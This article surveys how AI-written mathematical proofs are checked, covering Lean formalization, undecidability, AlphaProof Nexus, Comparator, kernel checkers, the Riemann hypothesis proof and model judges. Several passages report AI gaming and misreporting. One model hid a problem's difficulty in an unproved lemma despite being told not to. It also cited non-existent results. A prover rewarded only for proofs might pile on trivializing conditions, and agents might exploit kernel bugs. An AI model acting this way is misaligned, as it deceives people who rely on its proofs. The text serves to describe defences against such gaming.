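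In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) formalized 430 exercises from a graduate algebra textbook, with one mathematician preparing each statement and another reviewing it. They found comparing the formal statements with the exercises the most laborious part of the project, even though the material was standard. OpenAI's coding agent Codex produced at least one statement that compiled for 95.5% of the textbook's 1,966 exercises, but Claude Opus 4.7 rated only 51% of its files faithful. Some of the models' statements were empty. For instance, a model could define an exercise's central concept as "True", so that anything counted as an example of it.

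The human translators also made mistakes. One exercise says that the inverse of a product a₁a₂…aₙ is the product of the inverses in reverse order. The human-written Lean version kept the inverses in the original order, which makes the statement false in general, and Claude Opus 4.7 detected the error.

In another case, the error was in the textbook. The exercise is to show that, for an odd prime p and a positive whole number n, (1 + p) raised to the power pⁿ⁻² does not leave remainder 1 when divided by pⁿ. Aristotle found the counterexample n = 1, p = 3. In Lean's whole numbers, 1 − 2 is 0, so the exponent is 3⁰ = 1, and 1 + 3 = 4 does leave remainder 1 when divided by 3. The exercise was evidently meant for n of at least 2, since otherwise the exponent isn't a whole number. Lee and colleagues added that condition.

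### Why a counterexample settles more than a proof

A faithful translation of a true statement must also be true. So if the original is known to be true, a counterexample to the translation proves that the translation is unfaithful. Anyone can check the counterexample without having to judge the wording. For the 2007 olympiad problem, the check takes a few lines of arithmetic.

A counterexample to the formal statement shows that the translation is wrong only if the original is true, which is in doubt when a language model offers a new theorem. In one of their test sets, Mei and Douglas found a false claim about how well certain polynomials approximate a function. Their numerical test refuted the Lean version, but the translation was faithful and the error was in the source. When the truth of the original is unknown, a person therefore has to check whether the original excludes the counterexample,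 as the word "parallelogram" excludes a flat figure. If it does, the translation is wrong; otherwise, the original is false.

No test can prove that a translation is faithful. A proof shows that the formal statement is true, but a true statement can still mistranslate the problem, as the experts found in 17 cases. An equivalence proof shows that the translation agrees with a reference, but someone still has to check whether the reference is faithful, a regress that Kallel and El Louadi describe. Numerical tests cover only the points they sample, and back-translation depends on two language models interpreting the statements correctly. A translation that passes all these tests is more likely to be faithful, especially since the tests tend to miss different errors.

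Proving a formal statement certifies the original theorem if the formal statement implies it, even if the two don't match exactly. In Problem 2 from the 2026 IMO, two points must lie strictly inside certain triangles. MechGeo's translation also allowed them to lie on the edges, which makes the formal theorem slightly stronger than the original, so its proof also proves the original. Similarly, if you can prove a theorem for every D on the line BC, you don't have to decide which of the three readings the author intended.

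This suggests starting with as few conditions as possible and adding one only when a counterexample shows that the theorem needs it. Because each added condition narrows the theorem, someone has to confirm that the original problem includes it. Experts made these repairs in MechGeo. Shen and colleagues want to automate more of the checking, but a program rewarded only for finished proofs could keep adding conditions until the theorem became trivial.

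## What can certify proofs outside geometry?

A proof assistant can certify a proof outside geometry if the proof is already written in the assistant's formal language. No algorithm can decide every statement about whole numbers, so mathematics as a whole has no equivalent of Wu's method. But a proof assistant's kernel can check a formal proof on any subject and of any length. In 2026, AI systems wrote formal proofs for problems that had been open for decades, and for the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. People still have to confirm that the formal theorem states what they intended.

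### Why no algorithm can decide everything

Tarski's procedure settles every statement of elementary geometry with real coordinates. No procedure can do the same for whole numbers, because statements about whole numbers can describe computer programs, and no algorithm can answer every question about programs.

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved this independently in 1936. They first needed an exact definition of an algorithm, which Nesterov restates. A function f is computable if some Turing machine, an idealized computer with an endless tape, can turn the digits of any whole number n into the digits of f(n) and then stop. The argument is easier to follow with ordinary programs.

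Suppose a program H could always determine whether a given program stops or runs forever on a given input. You could then write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to determine whether P stops when given its own text. D then does the opposite, running forever if P would stop and stopping if P would run forever. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H's answer is that D stops, and it stops if H's answer is that D runs forever. H's answer is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

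Arithmetic has the same problem because you can code a list of numbers as a single number. For example, you can use the list as exponents of primes, so 3, 1, 2 becomes 2³ · 3¹ · 5² = 600. A complete run of a program is a list of the computer's successive states, so you can code it as one (very large) number too. "P stops" then means "there is a number that codes a complete run of P", which you can write with only addition, multiplication and logical words. An algorithm that decided all such statements would therefore do what H does.

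It also follows that any list of axioms a program can recognize, if it proves no false statements about whole numbers, leaves some true ones without a proof. If the axioms proved every true statement, a program could decide any statement S by going through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found one for S or for "not S". One of the two is true, so the search would always end, but no such decision procedure exists. Kurt Gödel had reached the same conclusion about axioms in 1931 by a different route.

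Building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that for any program, you can write down a polynomial equation that has a whole-number solution exactly when the program stops. So no algorithm can decide which of these equations have whole-number solutions, although Gröbner bases can be used to decide which have complex solutions.

The theory of the real numbers avoids undecidability because Tarski's language can't express "x is a whole number". Quantifier elimination turns any condition on a single real number x into comparisons between polynomials in x. These divide the number line into finitely many points and intervals, and within each piece the condition is either always true or always false. The whole numbers are infinitely many separate points, so no such condition is true of exactly the whole numbers. If you add the sine function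 to the language, you can define them by sin(πx) = 0, and the theory is no longer decidable.

### Deciding and checking

A program can still check a proof, because it only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones. But undecidability means that no program can calculate, from a statement alone, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. With such a limit, you could try every proof up to that length, and if none worked, you would know that the statement has no proof. That would be a decision procedure for provable statements, but no such procedure exists. Some short statements therefore have only enormously long proofs, and others have neither a proof nor a disproof, so a search for either would never end.

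As with cofactors, it doesn't matter how a person or a program finds the proof, because the finished formal proof is the certificate.

### Algebra inside a larger proof

Algebraic procedures survive in this setting as tactics, which finish off the parts of a proof that are about polynomials. As an example, take the theorem that x² − 2y² = 1 has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers. One solution is x = 3, y = 2. If (x, y) is a solution, then so is (3x + 4y, 2x + 3y), because

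(3x + 4y)² − 2(2x + 3y)² − 1 = 1·(x² − 2y² − 1)

This is a certificate of the kind used in geometry, with the single cofactor 1. In Lean, the linear_combination tactic takes the cofactor and proves the identity by expanding both sides. The rule leads from (3, 2) to (17, 12) and then to (99, 70). Each solution is larger than the one before, so there are infinitely many. The person or model writing the proof has to supply this last step, which is an argument by induction.

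The certificate works for whole numbers because the identity holds for any numbers. But a failed search for cofactors means less here than in geometry. For example, if x² = 2y² for whole numbers x and y, then y = 0. No cofactors can prove this, because the real numbers x = √2, y = 1 satisfy the hypothesis but not the conclusion. A proof needs a fact about whole numbers, such as that you can't keep halving a nonzero whole number and getting whole numbers forever.

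### AlphaProof Nexus and the Erdős problems

In May 2026, Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Nexus, a system that searches for Lean proofs of open problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared in *Science* on 8 October (Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus, *KI in der Mathematik*, 2026).

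The system starts with a Lean file that contains the theorem and, in place of a proof, the word "sorry", a placeholder that Lean accepts. A language model may edit only the marked parts of the file. After every turn, Lean compiles the draft, and the model receives any error messages. At the end, a validator checks that the theorem statement is unchanged and that no "sorry" remains.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the system on 353 formal statements of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each, and two had been open for 56 years. According to Aarhus University, where one of the researchers works, the system ran for hours or days. Each check takes only a small part of that time, since Lean runs one after every turn and a search can have up to 3,000 rounds of several turns each.

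After each success, experts on the team confirmed that the Lean statement meant the same as the original problem. Problem 125 shows why this check mattered. Let A be the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the set of numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. For example, 12 is in A because it is 110 in base 3, and 5 is in B because it is 11 in base 4, so 17 is the sum of a number in A and a number in B. The problem is to determine whether the set of all such sums has positive density.

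The original wording didn't specify which kind of density. The *natural density* of a set is the share of the numbers up to N that belong to it, in the limit as N grows. Some sets don't have one because the share never settles. For example, numbers with an odd number of digits make up about 9% of the numbers up to 99, 91% of those up to 999, and 9% of those up to 9,999. The *lower density* is the lowest level that the share keeps coming back to, here about 9%, and it always exists. AlphaProof Nexus first found a proof that used natural density. After the wording changed to lower density, the system solved that version too, by proving that the lower density is zero.

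A similar misunderstanding came up with a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. The problem asks whether two families of functions are the same. The system solved it for real-valued functions, but Green explained that the problem was meant for complex-valued ones. The team then found a likely counterexample numerically, and the system proved that it was one.

Another 492 conjectures came from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, and a language model wrote their formal statements. To guard against wrong definitions, the system first had to prove that each formal definition gave the correct first few terms of its sequence. It proved 44 conjectures that a manual review found to be new and correctly translated.

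The failed attempts show what Lean's check prevents. The model often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even after being told not to. In other drafts, it attributed unproved lemmas to published results that didn't exist. A hurried reader of an ordinary paper might believe such a citation, but the validator rejects any file that still contains a "sorry".

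Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tracks 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and were selected as especially interesting and difficult. It now lists 17 as solved. Cao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *MechMath Agent Team*, describe a system in which one AI agent writes a proof in words and another uses Lean to check it. The system solved 11 problems in two months.

### What a compiled file can hide

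A Lean file can compile without errors and still not prove the theorem in its title. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives four questions to ask about a proof, especially one written by AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, sums them up roughly as follows:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
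2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

Buzzard gives a short formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement still compiles, and only a proof of it would fail to compile.

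Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the Lean code always covered the main theorem. Buzzard has no reason to expect the other files to fail his tests, but as of mid-November nobody had run the tests on all of them.

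**Compiling** a Lean proof can require a powerful computer. In September, Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 13 million lines of code. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, isolated from his files, because compiling a Lean file can run any program its author put in it.

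Any Lean file can add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, so someone could declare a famous conjecture as an axiom and "prove" it on the next line. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones. The list also shows whether any part of the proof is unfinished.

An altered definition is harder to spot. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. If a file defines "prime" as "odd", the conjecture has a one-line proof that uses no extra axioms. Its statement still looks correct unless you check the definition, which could be anywhere in a library of millions of lines.

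The usual defence is to keep the statement in a separate file. A person writes a short "challenge" file containing the theorem, without a proof, and using definitions from a trusted library. A program called Comparator then checks whether the long file proves exactly this theorem. According to Lean's page on Comparator, the user specifies which theorems to compare and which axioms to permit. In a forum discussion archived by the Lean community (2025), one member recalled an earlier proposal for a system to register verified proofs, and said that people immediately thought of many ways to cheat it. A registry called Palomar opened in August 2026. Tao (2026) introduces it in *Palomar* as a response to the difficulty non-experts have in making these checks.

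A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. According to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026), people found very few such bugs for many years, but AI models became good at finding them in 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug because that was easier than proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

One protection is to export the proof from Lean and run several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wanted a checker that was itself proved correct. His first attempt interpreted every Lean expression as a set and justified each step of the checking in set theory, which was too slow to be practical. His later checker, con-leche, has a single formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, assuming set theory is consistent. Con-leche only checks proofs and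 does not search for them, unlike the verified Gröbner basis program that Grégoire and colleagues found slow.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, and there is no paper. Torres reports that Alpöge explained that written versions had come to more than 250,000 pages. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof are correct.

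The statement was the easy part, because it was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it before there was a proof, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½. The negative even numbers are also zeros, but the hypothesis has never covered them. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but Mathlib assigns it a value there, as it does for undefined angles, so the statement excludes 1 too.

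To check that Alpöge's files hadn't changed what these words mean, volunteers wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that the long proof ends in the same statement. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files used in the proof with the official ones, byte for byte, and found that the theorem depends only on the three standard axioms.

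Finding the proof took months of work with Claude, but checking it took much less time. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled the whole library on the day it was released. The exported proof is a 61.6-gigabyte file with about 1.5 million definitions and lemmas. An independent checker, nanoda, accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes on 64. Lean's own kernel, which uses only one thread, was still running that evening but had accepted the proof by the time of the joint statement.

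Another checker, lean4lean, went through the 175,187 files one by one and at first did not finish checking five of them. It stopped because their long calculations exceeded its limit on the number of steps, not because it had found a mistake, and all five passed when Sutherland raised the limit.

Readers still have to be careful about what the files prove. The files contain four more theorems, one of which extends the result to all Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. Many people call this extension the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians also use that name for larger families, but Sutherland points out that here it covers only Dirichlet L-functions.

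### What formal proof costs

Until recently, the main difficulty was the amount of human labour required. Flyspeck, the project Thomas Hales led to formalize the proof of Kepler's conjecture, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Hales compares this with the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which an AI system wrote in 11 days and which runs to 13 million lines. Buzzard had been formalizing a more modern proof of the same theorem, and congratulated Anthropic in Xena's *FLT* (2026) on finishing first. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own papers.

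The length of these proofs partly reflects how AI systems write. The company Math Inc. produced a formal proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions that had about 500,000 lines, later pruned to about 200,000. Extra lines make a proof slower to check and harder to reuse, but not less certain.

Missing library material is now the bigger obstacle, because it affects the statement as well as the proof. Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, but it still lacks large parts of modern mathematics. Just stating the Hodge conjecture formally, a famous problem in geometry, took more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and about 5,600 lines of its code define the terms in the theorem. Many of these lines describe the sporadic groups, 26 groups that fit no general pattern. In November,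 Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

He considers the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. According to the classification, a certain list of groups is complete. If a mistake in a definition had removed a real group from the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. This reasoning doesn't cover the opposite mistake, because a definition that lets in too many groups makes the theorem weaker but still provable.

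Axiom's definitions belong to Tau Ceti, a library written by AI. Other projects are more ambitious, and Hales mentions one that aims to formalize all known mathematics. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support that goal but fear that pursuing it as fast as possible would waste resources and probably cause lasting damage. Later theorems build on earlier definitions, so one wrong definition in a shared library can change the meaning of thousands of statements while every file still compiles.

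## How far can a proof in ordinary language be checked step by step?

A program can certify a step of an ordinary proof if someone translates the step faithfully into a formal language and a proof assistant accepts a proof of it. This works for many steps but fails for many other correct ones. The alternatives are verifiers trained on a proof assistant's verdicts and general language models that read and judge a proof. Both can handle almost any text, but they sometimes accept wrong steps and reject correct ones, so their verdicts are evidence but don't certify a step.

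### A proof with a gap

A short example from calculus shows how the methods differ. Take the graph of n·xⁿ(1 − x) between x = 0 and x = 1, where n is a positive whole number. The claim is that the area under the graph tends to 0 as n grows. Suppose a model gives this proof:

1. If x is at least 0 and less than 1, then xⁿ shrinks faster than n grows, so n·xⁿ(1 − x) tends to 0.
2. If x = 1, the factor 1 − x is 0, so the expression is 0 for every n.
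3. The expression therefore tends to 0 at every x from 0 to 1, so the area under its graph also tends to 0.

The claim is true, since the area is n/((n + 1)(n + 2)), which is about 0.08 for n = 10 and 0.01 for n = 100. Lines 1 and 2 are also correct. The problem is in line 3, which takes the limit at each x and then the area, although the claim is about the limit of the areas. Mathematicians call this exchanging a limit and an integral, and it can give the wrong answer. For example, n²·xⁿ(1 − x) also tends to 0 at every x, but the area under its graph is n times as large as the original area and tends to 1, because the graph has a peak that gets taller as it gets narrower.

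The gap could be closed by adding one sentence, which states that n·xⁿ(1 − x) is never greater than 1. This bound holds because each of the n terms in 1 + x + … + xⁿ⁻¹ is at least xⁿ, and multiplying this sum by 1 − x gives 1 − xⁿ. The dominated convergence theorem, a standard result, allows the exchange here if all the graphs stay below a fixed height. Without the added sentence, line 3 makes a true claim for an insufficient reason, so it passes a truth check but fails an inference check.

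### Proving each step in a proof assistant

The most demanding method turns each step into a small theorem. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) does this for textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis, the theory behind calculus. Its software keeps a list of everything a solution has assumed or claimed so far. For each new claim, it creates the task of proving that claim from the list. It then adds the claim to the list, even if it is still unproved, so a problem with one step doesn't prevent checking the next.

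Before software can check a proof written in ordinary language, it has to resolve ambiguities that human readers hardly notice. |x| can mean the absolute value of a number or the size of a set, and f⁻¹ can mean an inverse function or a power. A chain such as a < b < c becomes three separate claims: a < b, b < c and a < c. In ∫ 2x dx = x² + C, the left-hand side stands for every function whose derivative is 2x, so the formal version is an equation between two sets of functions.

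The outcome for line 3 of the example depends on what the list contains. If the formal task includes only some functions f₁, f₂, … that tend to 0 at every x, no prover can show that their areas tend to 0, and a good one might find the counterexample with n². But if the list also contains the formula n·xⁿ(1 − x), a strong prover could calculate the area or find the missing bound. Lean would then accept the step even though the written proof has a gap.

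Mao and colleagues point out that proof search looks for any proof of the goal, whereas a formalization that follows the text would show where the written proof has a gap. *FaithSieve* (2026) therefore treats a Lean proof of a step as strong evidence only if it concerns the same inference as the text and states it faithfully.

### Why correct steps fail

A step that fails such a test isn't necessarily wrong. The translation may be wrong instead, or the prover may not be good enough.

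Hu, Grechuk and colleagues (2025), in *StepProof*, tested sentence-by-sentence checking on correct solutions to grade-school word problems, so every failure was a false alarm. A small language model translated each sentence for the proof assistant Isabelle. On the first attempt, only 6.1% of the solutions passed completely. With up to ten tries per step, 27.9% did, but in half of the solutions no step passed. On 100 number theory problems, simple manual edits to the wording of the solutions doubled the share that passed completely, from 6% to 12%.

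ProofGap gives the models formal statements, so it doesn't test translation. Xie and colleagues have a Lean proof for each of its 26,116 steps, so a failure always reflects the limits of the prover. With eight attempts per step, three provers specialized in Lean proved between 32% and 35% of the steps. On a sample of 280 steps, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each proved 88%, leaving about one correct step in eight unproved. The specialized provers did worst on steps involving integrals that depend on a parameter, proving only 18% to 20% of them. Proofs about such integrals often exchange a limit and an integral, as line 3 does.

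*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole process in a university linear algebra course. Students wrote proofs in ordinary language, and the system translated each step into Lean, tried to prove it, and explained the result in English. Experts judged 56 of the 137 proofs fully correct. The system flagged 11 of these as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, so more than a quarter of the correct proofs failed the system's check.

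The figures for single steps look much better. The system wrongly rejected only 40 of 1,020 correct steps, or 4%, but one rejected step is enough to fail a proof. If each correct step has an independent 4% chance of rejection, the system will fail 18% of correct five-step proofs and 56% of correct twenty-step proofs.

Some of these steps failed because the student had taken an unusual approach. To answer quickly, the system relied on a library of lemmas built around the expected solutions, and it often had no suitable lemma for other approaches. Other steps failed because they left out what a human reader would assume. A student might write P = UΣV without saying that the letters stand for matrices, and the system might then treat them as ordinary numbers.

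Translation can also hide a mistake. For 22 of 117 incorrect steps, the Lean version didn't match what the student had written. In a typical case, the student forgot to transpose a matrix, so the dimensions in a product didn't match. Lean rejects such a product before any proof begins. The translating model kept revising its code until Lean accepted the statement, and so corrected the student's error. To guard against this, the system shows students an English version of each Lean statement. Students agreed with the experts on 83% of the mistranslated steps.

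A counterexample, such as n²·xⁿ(1 − x) for the inference in line 3, shows that a step is wrong. Without a proof or a counterexample, the step remains open. StepProof lets the user put such a step on hold and continue as if it were true. The interface marks the step in yellow, so a reader can see what the rest of the proof depends on.

### Training a verifier on Lean's verdicts

Lean can also help train a language model that later reads ordinary proofs without Lean. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) asked a model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, to prove theorems in numbered steps, each containing a sentence and the Lean code that carries it out. The model never saw Lean's response, so it couldn't correct its mistakes. When Lean rejected a step, another model call judged whether the mathematics was wrong or only the code.

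The researchers kept an incorrect proof only if its first failure seemed to be mathematical, and they labelled that step and every later one incorrect. The later steps may follow validly from the wrong one, but *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that a single false claim can make a whole argument unsound even if the rest is locally valid. This process produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, without any human labelling.

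A small model, Qwen3-4B, then learned to predict the labels from the sentences alone. For a proof that contains an error, its reward was

0.7·C·E + 0.3·V

where C is the share of correct steps it labels correct, E is the share of incorrect steps it labels incorrect, and V is 1 if its overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose the last two of six steps are wrong and the model flags only the sixth. Then C = 1, E = ½ and V = 1, so the reward is 0.65. Multiplying C by E keeps the model from earning a high reward by giving every step the same label.

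Training raised the share of proofs in which every step was labelled correctly from 48.2% to 74.7% on a test set of 200 proofs. The same training with a well-known set of human labels raised it to 60.3%. But the test set comes from the same process as the training data and probably shares its labelling errors. In an audit of the two most common classes of mathematical error, Claude Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 flagged steps in each class to be sound. According to Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, most of these were correct steps whose Lean code had failed.

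The verifier did less well on other test sets. On olympiad proofs graded by people, its average accuracy over correct and incorrect proofs was 66.4%, compared with 50% for guessing and 85.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 without special training. When the verifier chose among 16 attempts at the same problem, it picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

A version trained for longer also accepted a proof that used an algebraic identity with a wrong coefficient. A program would have found this mistake at once by expanding both sides, which is also how it checks cofactors.

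The labelling rule marks lines 1 and 2 of the calculus example correct and line 3 incorrect, because nothing before line 3 justifies the exchange. A well-trained verifier should predict the same labels. It also writes out its reasoning, but no program has checked that reasoning, so a reader who doubts the verdict has to recheck the mathematics.

### Checking a proof in blocks

A general language model can judge a proof without any formal training data. The simplest way is to show it the whole proof and ask it to find mistakes, but it can easily miss one in a long proof. The pseudo-formalization method of Barkallah and colleagues gives an ordinary proof the modular structure of a formal one. A model rewrites the proof in ordinary language as self-contained blocks, with no circular links between them, and then checks each block separately.

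For example, a proposed solution to a 2024 olympiad problem showed that a set S can't contain both a number d and its opposite, −d. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the non-zero numbers in S had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since S could contain 1 and −2. The two claims are far apart in the full text, but the block for the lemma puts them side by side, and the model detected the difference.

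In the calculus example, the block for line 3 would have the premise that the expression tends to 0 at every x, and the conclusion that the area tends to 0. A judge given only this block should spot the missing bound more easily. Another model call then collects the objections and selects the ones that matter at the user's chosen level of strictness. It would report line 3 on a strict setting, but might let the line pass on a lenient one because a single sentence repairs it.

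Barkallah and colleagues tested the block method with GPT-5.4 mini, running it eight times per proof and counting a step as wrong if any run flagged it. On 200 AI-written proofs of competition problems, it found about 90% of the wrong steps. A model that read the whole text found about as many, but the block method flagged 28% fewer correct steps as wrong. Both approaches did much worse on 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake. They missed roughly 40% of the known errors, though the block method missed fewer.

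The developers also tested a stronger model, GPT-5.5, on 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which referees had found 24 errors. With the block method, a single run found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% when the model read the whole text. Of the objections raised with the block method, 77% were justified. The developers acknowledge that the method doesn't provide the guarantee of a formal proof, but it works in areas of mathematics that formal libraries don't yet cover.

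### How often are model judges wrong?

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, tested model judges on 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts had marked each proof as valid or invalid and located the errors. The last column of the table counts a rejection only if the judge's explanation also agreed with the experts' analysis:

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
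|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

No judge did well in every column. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly all the valid proofs but also most of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 was stricter. In one analysis, it accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones. In 94 of the 95 rejections it was too strict, for example treating a customary omission or unusual notation as a serious error. Of the 112 invalid proofs, 74 contained faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap or a circular argument, and 25 were incomplete or referred wrongly to earlier steps.

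These rates would probably be lower for ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which an automatic verifier had been unsure. Stronger models have also come out since. In an earlier test, reported in *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 judged 90.8% of competition proofs correctly.

Human graders make mistakes too. Two experts agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that Dekoninck and colleagues had graded twice. If each expert is wrong with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

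(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives p ≈ 5%. The true rate could be higher, because both experts may miss a subtle error. Partial credit is harder to agree on. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 olympiad solutions and had two people score each from 0 to 7. The two graders gave the same score in 58% of cases and were within one point in 85%. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the human scores as closely as the two graders agreed with each other.

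Judging a proof is much easier for a model that also has a correct solution to compare it with. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that, given such a solution, open-weight models decide whether a proof passes about as well as leading models do, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. But a new proof of an open problem doesn't come with a reference solution.

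How much an acceptance tells you also depends on how many of the proofs are valid to begin with. Kong and colleagues trained their own judge on expert annotations and accepted a proof only if all eight runs approved it. On 94 test proofs, it accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and 15% of the invalid ones. If half of all submitted proofs are valid, an accepted proof is valid with a probability of

0.5·0.794 / (0.5·0.794 + 0.5·0.15) ≈ 84%

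If only one in ten submitted proofs is valid, the probability that an accepted proof is valid falls to 37%. That rate may be closer to what happens when a model tries many hard problems. Formal proof checking doesn't have this weakness, because a kernel without bugs accepts no invalid proofs, however many it receives.

Running a judge again helps less than you might expect, because a model tends to overlook the same error each time. If each run missed an error independently with probability ½, eight runs would all miss it only once in 256 times. On the research proofs with referee reports, extra runs barely increased the number of errors that GPT-5.5 found when it read the whole text. With the block method, extra runs raised the share of errors found from 66% to 71%.

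Using different models doesn't fully solve this either. On the LeanPRM test set, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol all mislabelled the same 26 of 200 proofs, though errors in the test set's own labels may explain some of those cases.

### Arguments about the world

Guo and colleagues note that developers have also applied formal checking to tax rules, legal arguments and medical reasoning. In these fields too, a program can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true. This rarely matters in mathematics, because a theorem states its own hypotheses, such as AB = AC, and nobody has to measure a triangle to check them. An argument about the world usually asserts its premises as facts, and someone has to establish them.

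Suppose a language model gives a tenant this advice:

1. The lease lets you leave without notice if the flat is uninhabitable.
2. The heating has been broken for two weeks.
3. So you may leave without notice.

A logic checker would reject this argument because no premise connects the lack of heating to the word "uninhabitable". The missing premise is that a flat without heating for two weeks is uninhabitable. Once it is added, the conclusion follows, and a checker can confirm that it follows as mechanically as it confirms that 12 is even.

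The check is useful because it exposes the missing premise so that people can debate it. But logic can't settle whether the premise is true. "Uninhabitable" is vague, and the answer may depend on the season, the local law or a judge. A careless translation can also hide the premise. If the translator formalizes line 2 as "the flat is uninhabitable", the checker accepts the original argument without requiring the missing premise.

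A valid argument can still give some assurance if its premises are only likely. Its conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, so the probability that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. With three premises that are each 90% likely, the conclusion is at least 70% likely. With ten such premises the sum reaches 100%, so the check no longer guarantees any minimum probability for the conclusion.

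Everyday rules also have exceptions. In ordinary logic, adding a premise never invalidates a proof. But if the tenant broke the heating, the advice may be wrong even though lines 1 and 2 are still true. A faithful formal version of line 1 would have to list every exception that matters, and the lease might not list them all.

A language model judging the argument can at least question a premise, because it has learned a lot about leases and heating. Barkallah and colleagues expect dividing an argument into blocks to help in other fields too, such as the empirical sciences, but they have tested the method only on mathematics. Some of a model's objections would also be wrong outside mathematics, and someone would have to measure the error rate for each field.

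### How the model found its answer

A correct proof doesn't necessarily show how the model reached its conclusion. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Ananthula and Kumarappan trained language models to write explanations that convey a verifier's verdict, such as whether Lean accepts a proof. The explanations could convey the verdict without reflecting how the model had reached its answer.

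This doesn't affect the theorem, but it matters if you read the proof to judge how the model will do on the next problem. In the calculus example, a model could calculate the area for n = 10 and n = 100, guess that the limit is 0, and then write a proof that includes the missing bound. Every step would pass the check, but the proof wouldn't mention the guess.
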